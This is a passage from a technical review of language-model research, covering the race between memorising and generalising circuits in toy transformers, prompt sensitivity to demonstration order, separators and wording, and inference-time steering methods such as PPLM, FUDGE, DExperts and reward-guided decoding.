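The lower threshold comes from a race between the circuits for 2-Gen and memorising. 2-Gen depends on an induction head, which needs two attention layers. Neither layer helps much without the other, so the loss hardly changes at first. Weak correlations in the data strengthen both layers until the loss suddenly drops. The time this takes does not depend on *K*, while memorising takes longer with more chains.

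The circuit that gets ahead during training tends to dominate the network's prediction. Gibson and colleagues treat this prediction as a mixture, $\vartheta \hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\hat\pi_b$, of the predictions of circuits *a* and *b*. Training increases $\vartheta$ when *a* predicts better. Updates to *a* are proportional to $\vartheta$ and those to *b* to $1-\vartheta$, so *b* then learns more slowly. Near the threshold, each of 64 training runs that differed only in random seed either formed the induction head early or did not form it at all.

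The researchers tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold.

Generalisation disappears between the thresholds because 2-Mem has a lower loss on the training chains than 2-Gen. In the example, 2-Mem gives the most likely next state after A B C a probability of 0.79, while 2-Gen gives it 0.33. Training favours 2-Mem because the loss is computed only on chains in the list. The network learns 2-Gen first because it is faster to learn, then replaces it with 2-Mem.

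The upper threshold, $K_2^*$, seems to be a limit on capacity. The time from the appearance of 2-Gen to its replacement grew roughly as $(K_2^* - K)^{-2}$, which becomes infinite at $K = K_2^*$. Extrapolating from this fit gave a threshold of about 7,000, while extrapolating from the fraction of chains that the network memorised gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit fell tenfold when the researchers removed one hidden layer from the MLP that retrieves the transition probabilities.

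That circuit works through a function vector. The second attention layer averages information about all the transitions so far into one vector, and the MLP after it combines this vector with the current state. When the researchers inserted the vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the predictions followed the first chain's table. But the same circuit could generalise if the vector was large enough and the training chains varied enough. Finding a function vector in a language model therefore does not show that the model is retrieving a task from pretraining.

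### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same kind of transition with one formula. They trained transformers on linear regression, on classification and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. They modelled each network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The memorising one has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

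$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

*N* is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor has most of the weight. As *N* grows, the loss term catches up. The two predictors have equal weight at

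$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

A longer list of tasks takes more space to store, which raises $\Delta C$. It also covers the possible tasks more densely, which shrinks the advantage $\Delta L$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio $\Delta C/\Delta L$ would make generalisation last four times as long. If $\Delta L$ shrank to almost nothing, generalisation could last indefinitely.

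Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent inside $\Delta C$) for each set of 11 training runs. On average, the formula then explained 97 percent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and agreed with 92 percent of the classification results. Wider MLPs memorised more, which appeared in the fit as a smaller complexity penalty. The estimate of complexity is the weakest part, as the researchers acknowledge, because a short computer program may still be hard for a transformer to implement.

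The formula also doesn't account for how quickly competing circuits learn relative to each other. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, slowing the induction head's learning changed the outcome, even though it didn't change any predictor's loss or complexity. The formula could reflect such an effect only through its fitted constants.

The two accounts also bear on whether Raventós and colleagues' threshold is permanent. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly toward memorisation even with many tasks, and they dispute the claim that extra training above the threshold only improves generalisation. A capacity limit like the one Gibson and colleagues propose would stop the drift only when the list of tasks is too long for the network to store.

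### From toy models to language models

The toy experiments show that ordinary next-token training can produce either recognition or learning, and that one cannot tell which a network uses from good results on familiar tasks. Their thresholds do not carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues' threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of variables, and it also changed with the training settings and, in small networks, with network size. They note that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks, so nobody can say which side of such a threshold a language model is on.

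The new tasks in these experiments also differ only modestly from those in training. A new chain has different transition probabilities but comes from the same distribution as the training chains, and a new regression problem is still linear. The private-message test likewise paired unfamiliar writers with a familiar kind of question. None of these results shows that a model can learn a kind of task unlike anything in its training.

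There is some evidence that task recognition and task learning also compete in language models. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities during pretraining and found that stronger competition between them was associated with worse in-context learning. The researchers also combined two small models adaptively, and together these outperformed a model with more than twice as many weights. The competition resembles the race in the toy transformers, but a correlation between the abilities does not identify the circuits behind them.

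## Why small changes to a prompt change the answer

Prompt sensitivity is variation in a model's output caused by prompt changes that don't change the meaning of the task, such as reordering the demonstrations or replacing a line break with a comma. In early work on the problem, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied label bias, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied the order of demonstrations, and Sclar and colleagues (2023) studied format. Later studies have tried to separate these effects by varying one part of the prompt at a time.

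### Choice and order of demonstrations

The writer of a few-shot prompt has to choose demonstrations and order them. Most researchers have focused on the choice, assuming that it matters more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Order Matters*, using 14 open models with 0.5 billion to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. For each data set, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, arranged each set in ten orders, and measured the accuracy of each of the 100 resulting prompts on 500 test questions.

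Li and colleagues measured sensitivity to order as the standard deviation across ten orders of one set of demonstrations. To measure sensitivity to choice, they had to make the orders of different sets comparable, so they sorted every set by label and alphabetically, applied the same rearrangement to each, and took the standard deviation across sets. The standard deviation averaged 2.25 percentage points for choice and 1.97 for order. The difference was larger for tasks with free-form answers, such as mathematics problems, where choice had 46 percent more effect than order. GPT-5 nano, however, was more sensitive to order than to choice.

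A standard deviation of 2 points is modest. If the accuracies of ten orders follow a bell curve, the best and worst would typically differ by about 6 points.

One cause of order effects is recency bias, the preference for the latest labels that the brakes in Gao and Gao's circuit reduce.

### Separators and format

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the question mark. The table shows the results, in percentage points, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

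| Model | MMLU, best minus worst | MMLU, standard deviation | ARC-Challenge, best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The gap of nearly 30 points is between the best and worst of 30 separators, so the standard deviation better indicates how much an arbitrary choice would typically affect the score. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the separator. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the gap was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

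To look for the cause, Su and colleagues used a task where the model must find a given key in the demonstrations and return its value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. The right key's influence on the output was 25 percent higher with a line break than with a space. A clear boundary may help attention heads find the relevant demonstration, but this evidence is only a correlation, since a model that answers correctly for any reason will probably depend more on the right key.

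### Wording and spelling

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared seven types of modification in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion weights:

- a synonym in the first half of the prompt template
- a synonym in the second half
- a small shift in the positions of tokens
- a larger change in token order
- typing errors
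- errors in spacing, capitals or punctuation
- a paraphrase of one to three words

Researchers made three variants of each type of prompt modification, drew 500 questions from each data set, and measured how far each modification moved the vectors inside the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the vectors furthest on open-ended instructions, followed by errors in spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. On multiple-choice questions, changes in token position had more effect than synonyms.

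A misspelled word may split into several unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. This could explain why typing errors affect a model's answer more than paraphrases do. A human reader might well rank the two the other way round, because a paraphrase can change the meaning and a typing error rarely does.

The effect of a wording also depends on the question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four fine-tuned models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, on 11 data sets with 5 to 15 templates each. The measure compares two gaps between the best and worst templates, one for the whole data set and one for individual questions:

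$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{gap for the data set}}{\text{average gap for a question}}$$

Suppose two templates give different results on four questions out of ten, and the first template is right on three of those four. The average gap per question is 0.4, but the templates' overall accuracies differ by only 0.2, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Sadrieh found an average $\rho$ of 54 percent, so more than half of the variation came from templates that suited some questions and not others. Comparing overall accuracy would miss this variation.

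Some wordings seem better in general. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which covers 132,000 prompt variants, reports that high-performing prompts also produce less variable results. These prompts tend to contain technical terms from the subject and explicit instructions.

The effect of wording is hard to test fairly because a new wording can slightly change the task. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one sentence follows from another, using prompts that emphasised support, contradiction or missing information. They conclude that such prompts move the answers in a particular direction. When the answer changes, it may therefore be a reasonable response to the new emphasis.

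### Label bias and contextual calibration

A model can favour a label regardless of the query. Besides recency bias, Sadrieh describes a bias toward the label that occurs most often in the demonstrations and another toward tokens common in pretraining text. A change to the prompt can strengthen or weaken any of these biases, which may be enough to change the answer when two labels are almost equally likely.

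Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, estimates the bias and removes it. The user replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability $b_i$ of each label. For a real query with label probabilities $p_i$, the corrected probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i/b_i}{\sum_j p_j/b_j}$$

Suppose the empty input gives labels A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the real input gives 0.6 and 0.4. The model appears to choose A. Dividing each label's probability on the real input by its probability on the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333 for B. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become about 0.39 and 0.61. The answer flips to B because the real input lowered the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.6, which is evidence for B.

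The correction assumes that a neutral input should give every label the same probability. If 70 percent of the real cases belong to label A, removing the model's bias toward A could make its answers worse. The empty input also might not be neutral, since "N/A" in place of a film review could look like a complaint.

The corrected answer can depend on how the bias is estimated. Batch Calibration, a later method that Sadrieh describes, estimates the bias from the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled inputs. If those averaged 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, the corrected probabilities in the example would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the answer would remain A.

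The position of an answer can also bias a model, for example towards choosing option A too often in multiple-choice questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the answer options on the US law school admission test for eight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found no meaningful effect on their performance. Older results on label bias may therefore not apply to reasoning models.

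### From a changed prompt to a changed output

Liu and Chu explain the step from internal vectors to answers with an approximation. Let *h* be the internal vector for the original prompt at some layer, and $\Delta h$ the change that a modification causes. For a small change, the log probability of the next token *y* changes by

$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx g \cdot \Delta h, \qquad |g \cdot \Delta h| \le \|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

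where the gradient *g* contains the sensitivity of the log probability to each entry of *h*. The right-hand inequality gives an upper limit on the approximate change.

For example, let *g* be (2, 0). A change to the prompt that moves *h* by (0, 5) does not change the probability, because the output does not depend on the second entry. A change that moves *h* by (0.5, 0) raises the log probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Direction matters as much as size, so the ranking of typing errors above paraphrases does not by itself show which changes more answers.

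In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last layers. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the upper limit still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained moved pictures of the same class closer together.

That contrast is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 for the classifier, and two vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Part of the growth could come from vectors being longer in later layers. Even with a high upper limit, the output may also change only a little. Two other findings give the explanation more support. Within each model family, a higher average limit was associated with higher measured sensitivity, and when Liu and Chu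 forced the internal vectors of two prompts to match at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

They also report that in nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. Raw logits are a questionable measure here, because a template could raise them all equally without changing the probabilities.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. For example, a program that checks for the letter B will mark "Paris" wrong even if Paris is option B. Scoring by the probabilities of fixed answer strings can also miss a right answer that the model would have given in another form. A new template can therefore change the score without changing the model's answer.

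One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It compared the usual scoring with scoring by another language model, which judged each response given the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the usual scoring and 0.5 points when the other model judged the responses. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave similar results.

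This is a serious problem for the separator study. Su and colleagues scored the open models by answer probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44 percent in their tests and 83 percent with Hua and colleagues' judge, while Gemma-2-9B averaged 61 and 90 percent. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but Su and colleagues' scoring probably missed many answers the models could have given. For GPT-4o, they searched the responses for answer letters. Its MMLU score ranged from 33 percent with a question mark as the separator to 79 percent with an @ sign, and some of that gap could come from answers in a form the search missed.

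Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if a new template corrects ten answers and spoils ten others. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, the 12 answers were all right or all wrong. The researchers present this as evidence of robustness, but it also means that correctness depended on the template for the other 27 percent. That share was 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

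Another test doesn't require correct answers. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), researchers gave models the same table of gene activity and two similar requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. Some models produced nearly identical lists for the two requests. Others produced lists with few genes in common, even where each prompt gave a stable list in repeated runs. The requests differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain part of the gap between the lists.

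Sadrieh warns that scoring by answer probabilities can also hide sensitivity. An answer counts as correct as long as the right option stays slightly more probable than the others, even if the text the model would write changes a great deal. Sadrieh therefore measured the overlap between the generated text and a reference answer. But this measure penalises synonyms, so the 54 percent figure may include some of the scoring error that Hua and colleagues describe.

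### Measurements on stronger models

Ku also gave the eight reasoning models three different prompts. One contained only a short request and the question, one described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one required a single-letter answer. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8. For both models, Ku established that scores under the different prompts were equivalent to within 2 percentage points. GPT-5 made so few mistakes that at most about 3 percent of its answers could have changed between right and wrong from one prompt to another.

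The two smallest models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, also showed no significant differences on these questions, but their results varied too much to establish equivalence. On a separate test of 77 questions, the 8-billion-weight model scored 53 percent with the short request and 70 percent with the demand for a single letter. On the larger set, it scored 63 percent with both. A small test set can make a model appear sensitive to the prompt by chance.

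Results were similar for medical decisions. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measures how well each model's decisions agreed across four equivalent phrasings of each request, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the harder of two settings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. Weaker open models often changed their decisions between phrasings.

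These results suggest that strong models are now quite robust to rewording on questions with a few fixed answers. However, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so the results do not directly measure the models of late 2026. A recent model can also still be sensitive to small prompt changes, as GPT-5 nano was to the order of demonstrations.

### What the remedies gain and cost

The easiest way to reduce a model's sensitivity to the character that separates examples is to name that character in the prompt. Su and colleagues added a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers), separated by #", which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on MMLU from 49.7 to 63.9 percent. However, sensitivity can increase even when the average improves. On CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 29.9 to 57.8 percent, but the gap between its scores with the best and worst separators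 grew from 29 to 46 points.

Reordering takes more work, because someone has to test many orders on labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach more than 98 percent of the best order's accuracy in classification, and that about 250 labelled examples sufficed. Testing even 16 orders on 250 examples requires 4,000 runs of the model. Reaching 98 percent of the best accuracy can also be only a small gain. If the best order scores 80 percent and an average one 77, choosing at random already achieves 96 percent of the best accuracy. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was also no better than average on another.

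Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, search more systematically. Their method gives each demonstration a score and samples orders in which high-scoring demonstrations tend to come first. It tests these orders, adjusts the scores toward the most accurate ones, and repeats. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on five classification tasks, in percent:

| Number of demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
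|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 74.3 |
| Order found by search | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

Four demonstrations in a good order did about as well as 16 in a fixed order. The search for a good order is done once per task, while a longer prompt adds computation to every query. With eight demonstrations, the search gained 9 points in telling subjective from objective sentences but less than half a point on film reviews.

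Adding more demonstrations doesn't reliably help either. In sorting questions by type, accuracy with a fixed order fell from 63.9 percent with eight demonstrations to 60.0 percent with 32. Su and colleagues also found that the choice between a space and a line break still mattered greatly as the number of demonstrations increased from two to ten.

Averaging over templates means running the same query with several phrasings and combining the label probabilities. It is the most direct way to reduce variation on individual questions, but 12 templates cost 12 runs for every query. If each template's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average over *m* templates has variance

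$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

If the errors from different templates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over four templates reduces the standard deviation by 21 percent and averaging over 12 reduces it by 26 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the templates share. Contextual calibration can remove a shared preference for one label, but it requires access to label probabilities and one extra run per prompt. It applies the same correction to every query, so it cannot remove an effect that varies between queries.

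A program can also rewrite the prompt. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* reports that a rewriter which adds technical terms and explicit instructions cut the variance of code generation results by up to 40.7 percent. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that rewording instructions improved quality by about 6 percent on average in three tasks, including summarisation. This does not show that the model became less sensitive to further rewording.

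None of these methods changes the model, so the sensitivity returns when the user stops applying them. Sadrieh instead trained models on several phrasings of each instruction. For 57 percent of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings pushed the weight in opposite directions, and ordinary training averages these conflicting updates. Combining only the updates that agree with the majority direction nearly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models, with little loss of accuracy. This method worked less well in the 8-billion-weight models, where Sadrieh trained small added matrices instead of all the weights.

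## Steering the choice of each token toward a wanted attribute

Rewording a prompt changes the next-token distribution only indirectly. Most methods that change it directly approximate the rule from the soup example, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the finished text will have the wanted attribute if that token comes next, then rescales the results.

### The reweighting rule

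Let *a* be the wanted attribute, $x_{<t}$ the text so far (including the prompt) and $x_t$ a candidate for the next token. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{p(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the model's own probability times the chance of the attribute. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the results. For three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

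| Token | Model's probability | Chance of the attribute | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is the chance that the text will have the attribute without steering. Steering only this token raises that chance to 0.54. Steering every later token with exact chances too would raise it to 1, because any token that ruled out the attribute would get probability zero. Real methods fall short because they have to estimate the chances.

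One could also generate complete texts and discard those without the attribute. This samples from the same distribution, but Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that it may be highly inefficient. In the example, it takes about three attempts to get a text with the attribute, but if only one text in 10,000 had the attribute, it would take about 10,000 attempts.

### Estimating the chance of the attribute

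PPLM, the method that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, works through the network's activations. For each new token, it takes these steps:

1. Run the language model, and use a small attribute model to estimate how likely the text is to have the attribute.
2. Calculate how the estimate depends on the attention keys and values stored for earlier tokens, and shift them slightly in the direction that raises it. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
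3. Run the language model with the shifted keys and values, and sample the next token from the new distribution.

The attribute model can be a list of topic words or a single-layer classifier. The shifts soon produce unnatural text if left unchecked, so PPLM also penalises distance from the unmodified distribution and mixes the two distributions before sampling.

Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM on a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights. They compared it with generating several texts and keeping the one that the attribute model scored highest. Human judges rated the results:

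| Method | On topic (%) | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency in the sentiment test (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 11.1 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Best of several texts | 15.8 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Shifted activations | 46.9 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

Picking the best of several generated texts helps only if some of them already have the attribute. GPT-2 often produced the right sentiment by chance, so picking worked as well as shifting the activations, without reducing fluency. Shifting the activations made a much larger difference for topic, which GPT-2 seldom got right by chance.

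PPLM evaluates a shift only by its effect on the next token. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, instead trains a predictor on partial texts. Each prefix of a training text is labeled by whether the full text has the attribute, so the predictor learns to estimate the probability used in the reweighting rule, that the finished text will have the attribute. During generation, FUDGE applies the rule to the language model's 200 most probable next tokens. It requires access to the model's logits but not its activations.

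Yang and Klein tested FUDGE by having it complete rhyming couplets from 154 first lines by Shakespeare. The second line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a predictor for each requirement and added the logarithms of the three predicted probabilities to the logits, which assumes that the requirements are independent. FUDGE succeeded on 44 percent of the couplets, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and none for PPLM. One of its lines ends in "pretty clear", to rhyme with "fear". Without "pretty", the rhyme would have come before the tenth syllable, too early in the line.

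The gain came with some loss of quality. Average perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose from 44.3 for the unmodified model to 70.9. FUDGE also cannot guarantee the attribute, since its predictor makes mistakes and the right token may not be among the 200 candidates. A program that blocked every word with the wrong metre or rhyme could succeed every time, but only because metre and rhyme, unlike formality and topic, can be checked word by word.

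### Comparing two distributions

The probability that a text has the wanted attribute can also be computed from models that generate text. *GeDi* (2020) uses a small language model trained to write text of a given class, such as polite or rude. If both classes were equally likely so far, and the next token has probability 0.02 in polite text and 0.005 in rude text, the probability of "polite" becomes 0.02/0.025, or 0.8. One run for each class gives these probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas a predictor like FUDGE's has to evaluate each candidate token separately. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes this as guiding the large model by contrast. GeDi's model is also trained to tell the classes apart, since models trained only to generate text tend to be weaker classifiers.

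DExperts uses an expert model, which favours the wanted kind of text, and an anti-expert, which favours the opposite. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the base model:

$$p(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here *z*, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\alpha = 1$, this multiplies each base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. If the two models describe the two kinds of text accurately, that ratio is proportional to the odds of the attribute by Bayes' theorem, whereas the reweighting rule uses the attribute's probability. In the example, the odds are 1/9, 1 and 9, and the three tokens get probabilities of about 0.05, 0.24 and 0.71. DExperts therefore steers more strongly than the rule requires, and token C,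 the base model's least probable choice, becomes the most probable.

Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, needs only one model. It runs the model once with a condition in the prompt, such as an instruction to be polite, and once without it:

$$p(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})\big)$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the condition has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary response to the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the difference. With $\alpha = \gamma - 1$, this matches the general formula for contrastive decoding that Wang and colleagues give in their survey of decoding methods. By Bayes' theorem, guidance is equivalent to

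$$p(x_t) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^{\gamma}$$

where the chances are those implied by the model's own response to the condition. With $\gamma = 2$, the probabilities in the example become 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50. Values above 1 no longer sample from the model's distribution given the attribute. Yang and Klein could have strengthened FUDGE in a similar way but chose not to for this reason.

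### Rewards in place of attributes

Some properties, such as helpfulness, come in degrees. Developers usually measure them with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers, which gives a complete answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). Maximising the score alone would favour any text that happened to score well, however strange. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the unmodified one:

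$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution over answers (the policy), and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. Writing out the divergence and combining the terms gives

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

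$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and does not depend on $\pi$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If the reward is the log probability of the attribute and $\beta$ is 1, the formula for $\pi^*$ is again Bayes' rule for complete texts.

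Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. The user prefers neutrality, so the left-leaning answer has a reward of 1 and the neutral answer a reward of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still gives the left-leaning answer 77 percent of the time. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) state in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that, in general, the worse answer stays more probable if the reference model's log ratio in its favour exceeds the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. In the example above, the log ratio is 2.2 and the difference is 1. The reward model is perfectly accurate in this example, so the bias comes entirely from the penalty.

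Wang, Lin and colleagues respond by exaggerating the reward. Rewards of 0 and 3 would make the neutral answer 69 percent likely. Berdoz and colleagues instead remove the reference model's preference. They take a model trained with DPO, a method of fine-tuning on preferences, and choose the token whose probability rose by the largest factor during training. This rule alone would favor a useless token whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, so they consider only tokens that are reasonably probable under the trained model. On UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with rated answers, one Llama model had an average reward of 0.68 with ordinary decoding and 2.21 with this method. Picking the better of two answers, which takes similar computation, gave 0.85.

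### The value of a partial answer

A reward model scores complete answers, but decoding chooses one token at a time. Value-guided decoding, also called controlled decoding, therefore uses a value function *V*, the average reward of the complete answers that could follow a partial one. It multiplies the probability of each candidate token by $e^{V/\beta}$.

The average reward is itself an approximation. The exact factor, found by summing $\pi^*$ over all continuations, is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose token A always leads to a reward of 1, while token B leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, but with $\beta = 1$ the exact factors are 2.7 for A and 4.2 for B, because later steering can favour the better continuations of B.

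Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the value. ARGS, which needs no training, adds each of the model's most probable next tokens to the text in turn and scores each resulting partial answer with an ordinary reward model. Controlled decoding trains a separate network on sampled answers to predict the final reward from a partial answer.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates on Qwen3-1.7B, using 100 general instructions and a separate reward model to score the results. The unsteered model scored 1.81 and ARGS scored −9.57. Steering with a value network trained to predict the final reward at every position scored 3.13. The network tended to give nearly the same value everywhere, which is little use for choosing between tokens. When Hu and colleagues required only the average of its predictions over an answer to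 match the reward, the score rose to 5.53.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Llama3-8B-Instruct. ARGS raised that model's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87, but controlled decoding did not work, although it had raised the average reward of Qwen3-8B from 2.76 to 3.09. Stronger steering made controlled decoding's results worse with one reward model, and the best setting with another gained only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Neither more training data nor different network designs helped. They concluded that the value function gave no meaningful estimate of the final reward, perhaps because it did not generalise from the training prompts to the test prompts.

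Their evaluation favored ARGS more than Hu and colleagues' did, because the same reward model guided decoding and scored the results. Even so, neither kind of estimate is reliable across models, and a developer would have to test either one on the model in question.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling works only with complete answers. It generates *N* of them, scores each with the reward model and returns the best. It does not need the logits, so it works with any model that can produce several answers.

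If a reward model judges *N* + 1 answers from the same model and there are no ties, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The best of the first *N* therefore beats the last with probability *N*/(*N* + 1), or 80 percent for *N* = 4. Picking the best of *N* also cannot make any answer more than *N* times as probable as it was. This is why it did so little for PPLM's rare topics, and it would have done nothing for the couplets, where the unmodified model never succeeded.

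Best-of-n sampling is hard to outperform for common attributes. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) compared several methods with best-of-1024 in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*. ARGS had a lower average reward than best-of-1024 in all 12 combinations of model, reward model and data set, though it used far less computation.

The paper's own method, AISP, generates the 1,024 answers in 32 rounds of 32, adding random noise to the vector that the model converts into logits. After each round, it averages the noise, giving more weight to the noise behind high-reward answers, and centres the next round's noise on that average. AISP had the highest average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations. On one data set, it raised Llama-3-8B's average from −2.38 to −1.39, and GPT-4 preferred its answers in 51 percent of comparisons and those of best-of-1024 in 42 percent. However, the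 32 rounds have to run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its answers at once.

### Intervening at only some tokens

Most tokens in an answer offer little choice, but an error in the value function can do harm at any of them. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the value function only where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, and the best threshold was usually about 1. The distribution 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, so with a threshold of 1 the method would not change it.

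Results usually peaked when Hu and colleagues steered between 20 and 80 percent of tokens. In most settings, steering about 20 percent matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering the same share of tokens at random worked less well, so the gain depends on which tokens the method steers. Entropy is still a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because a token the model is sure of can also send an answer in a bad direction.

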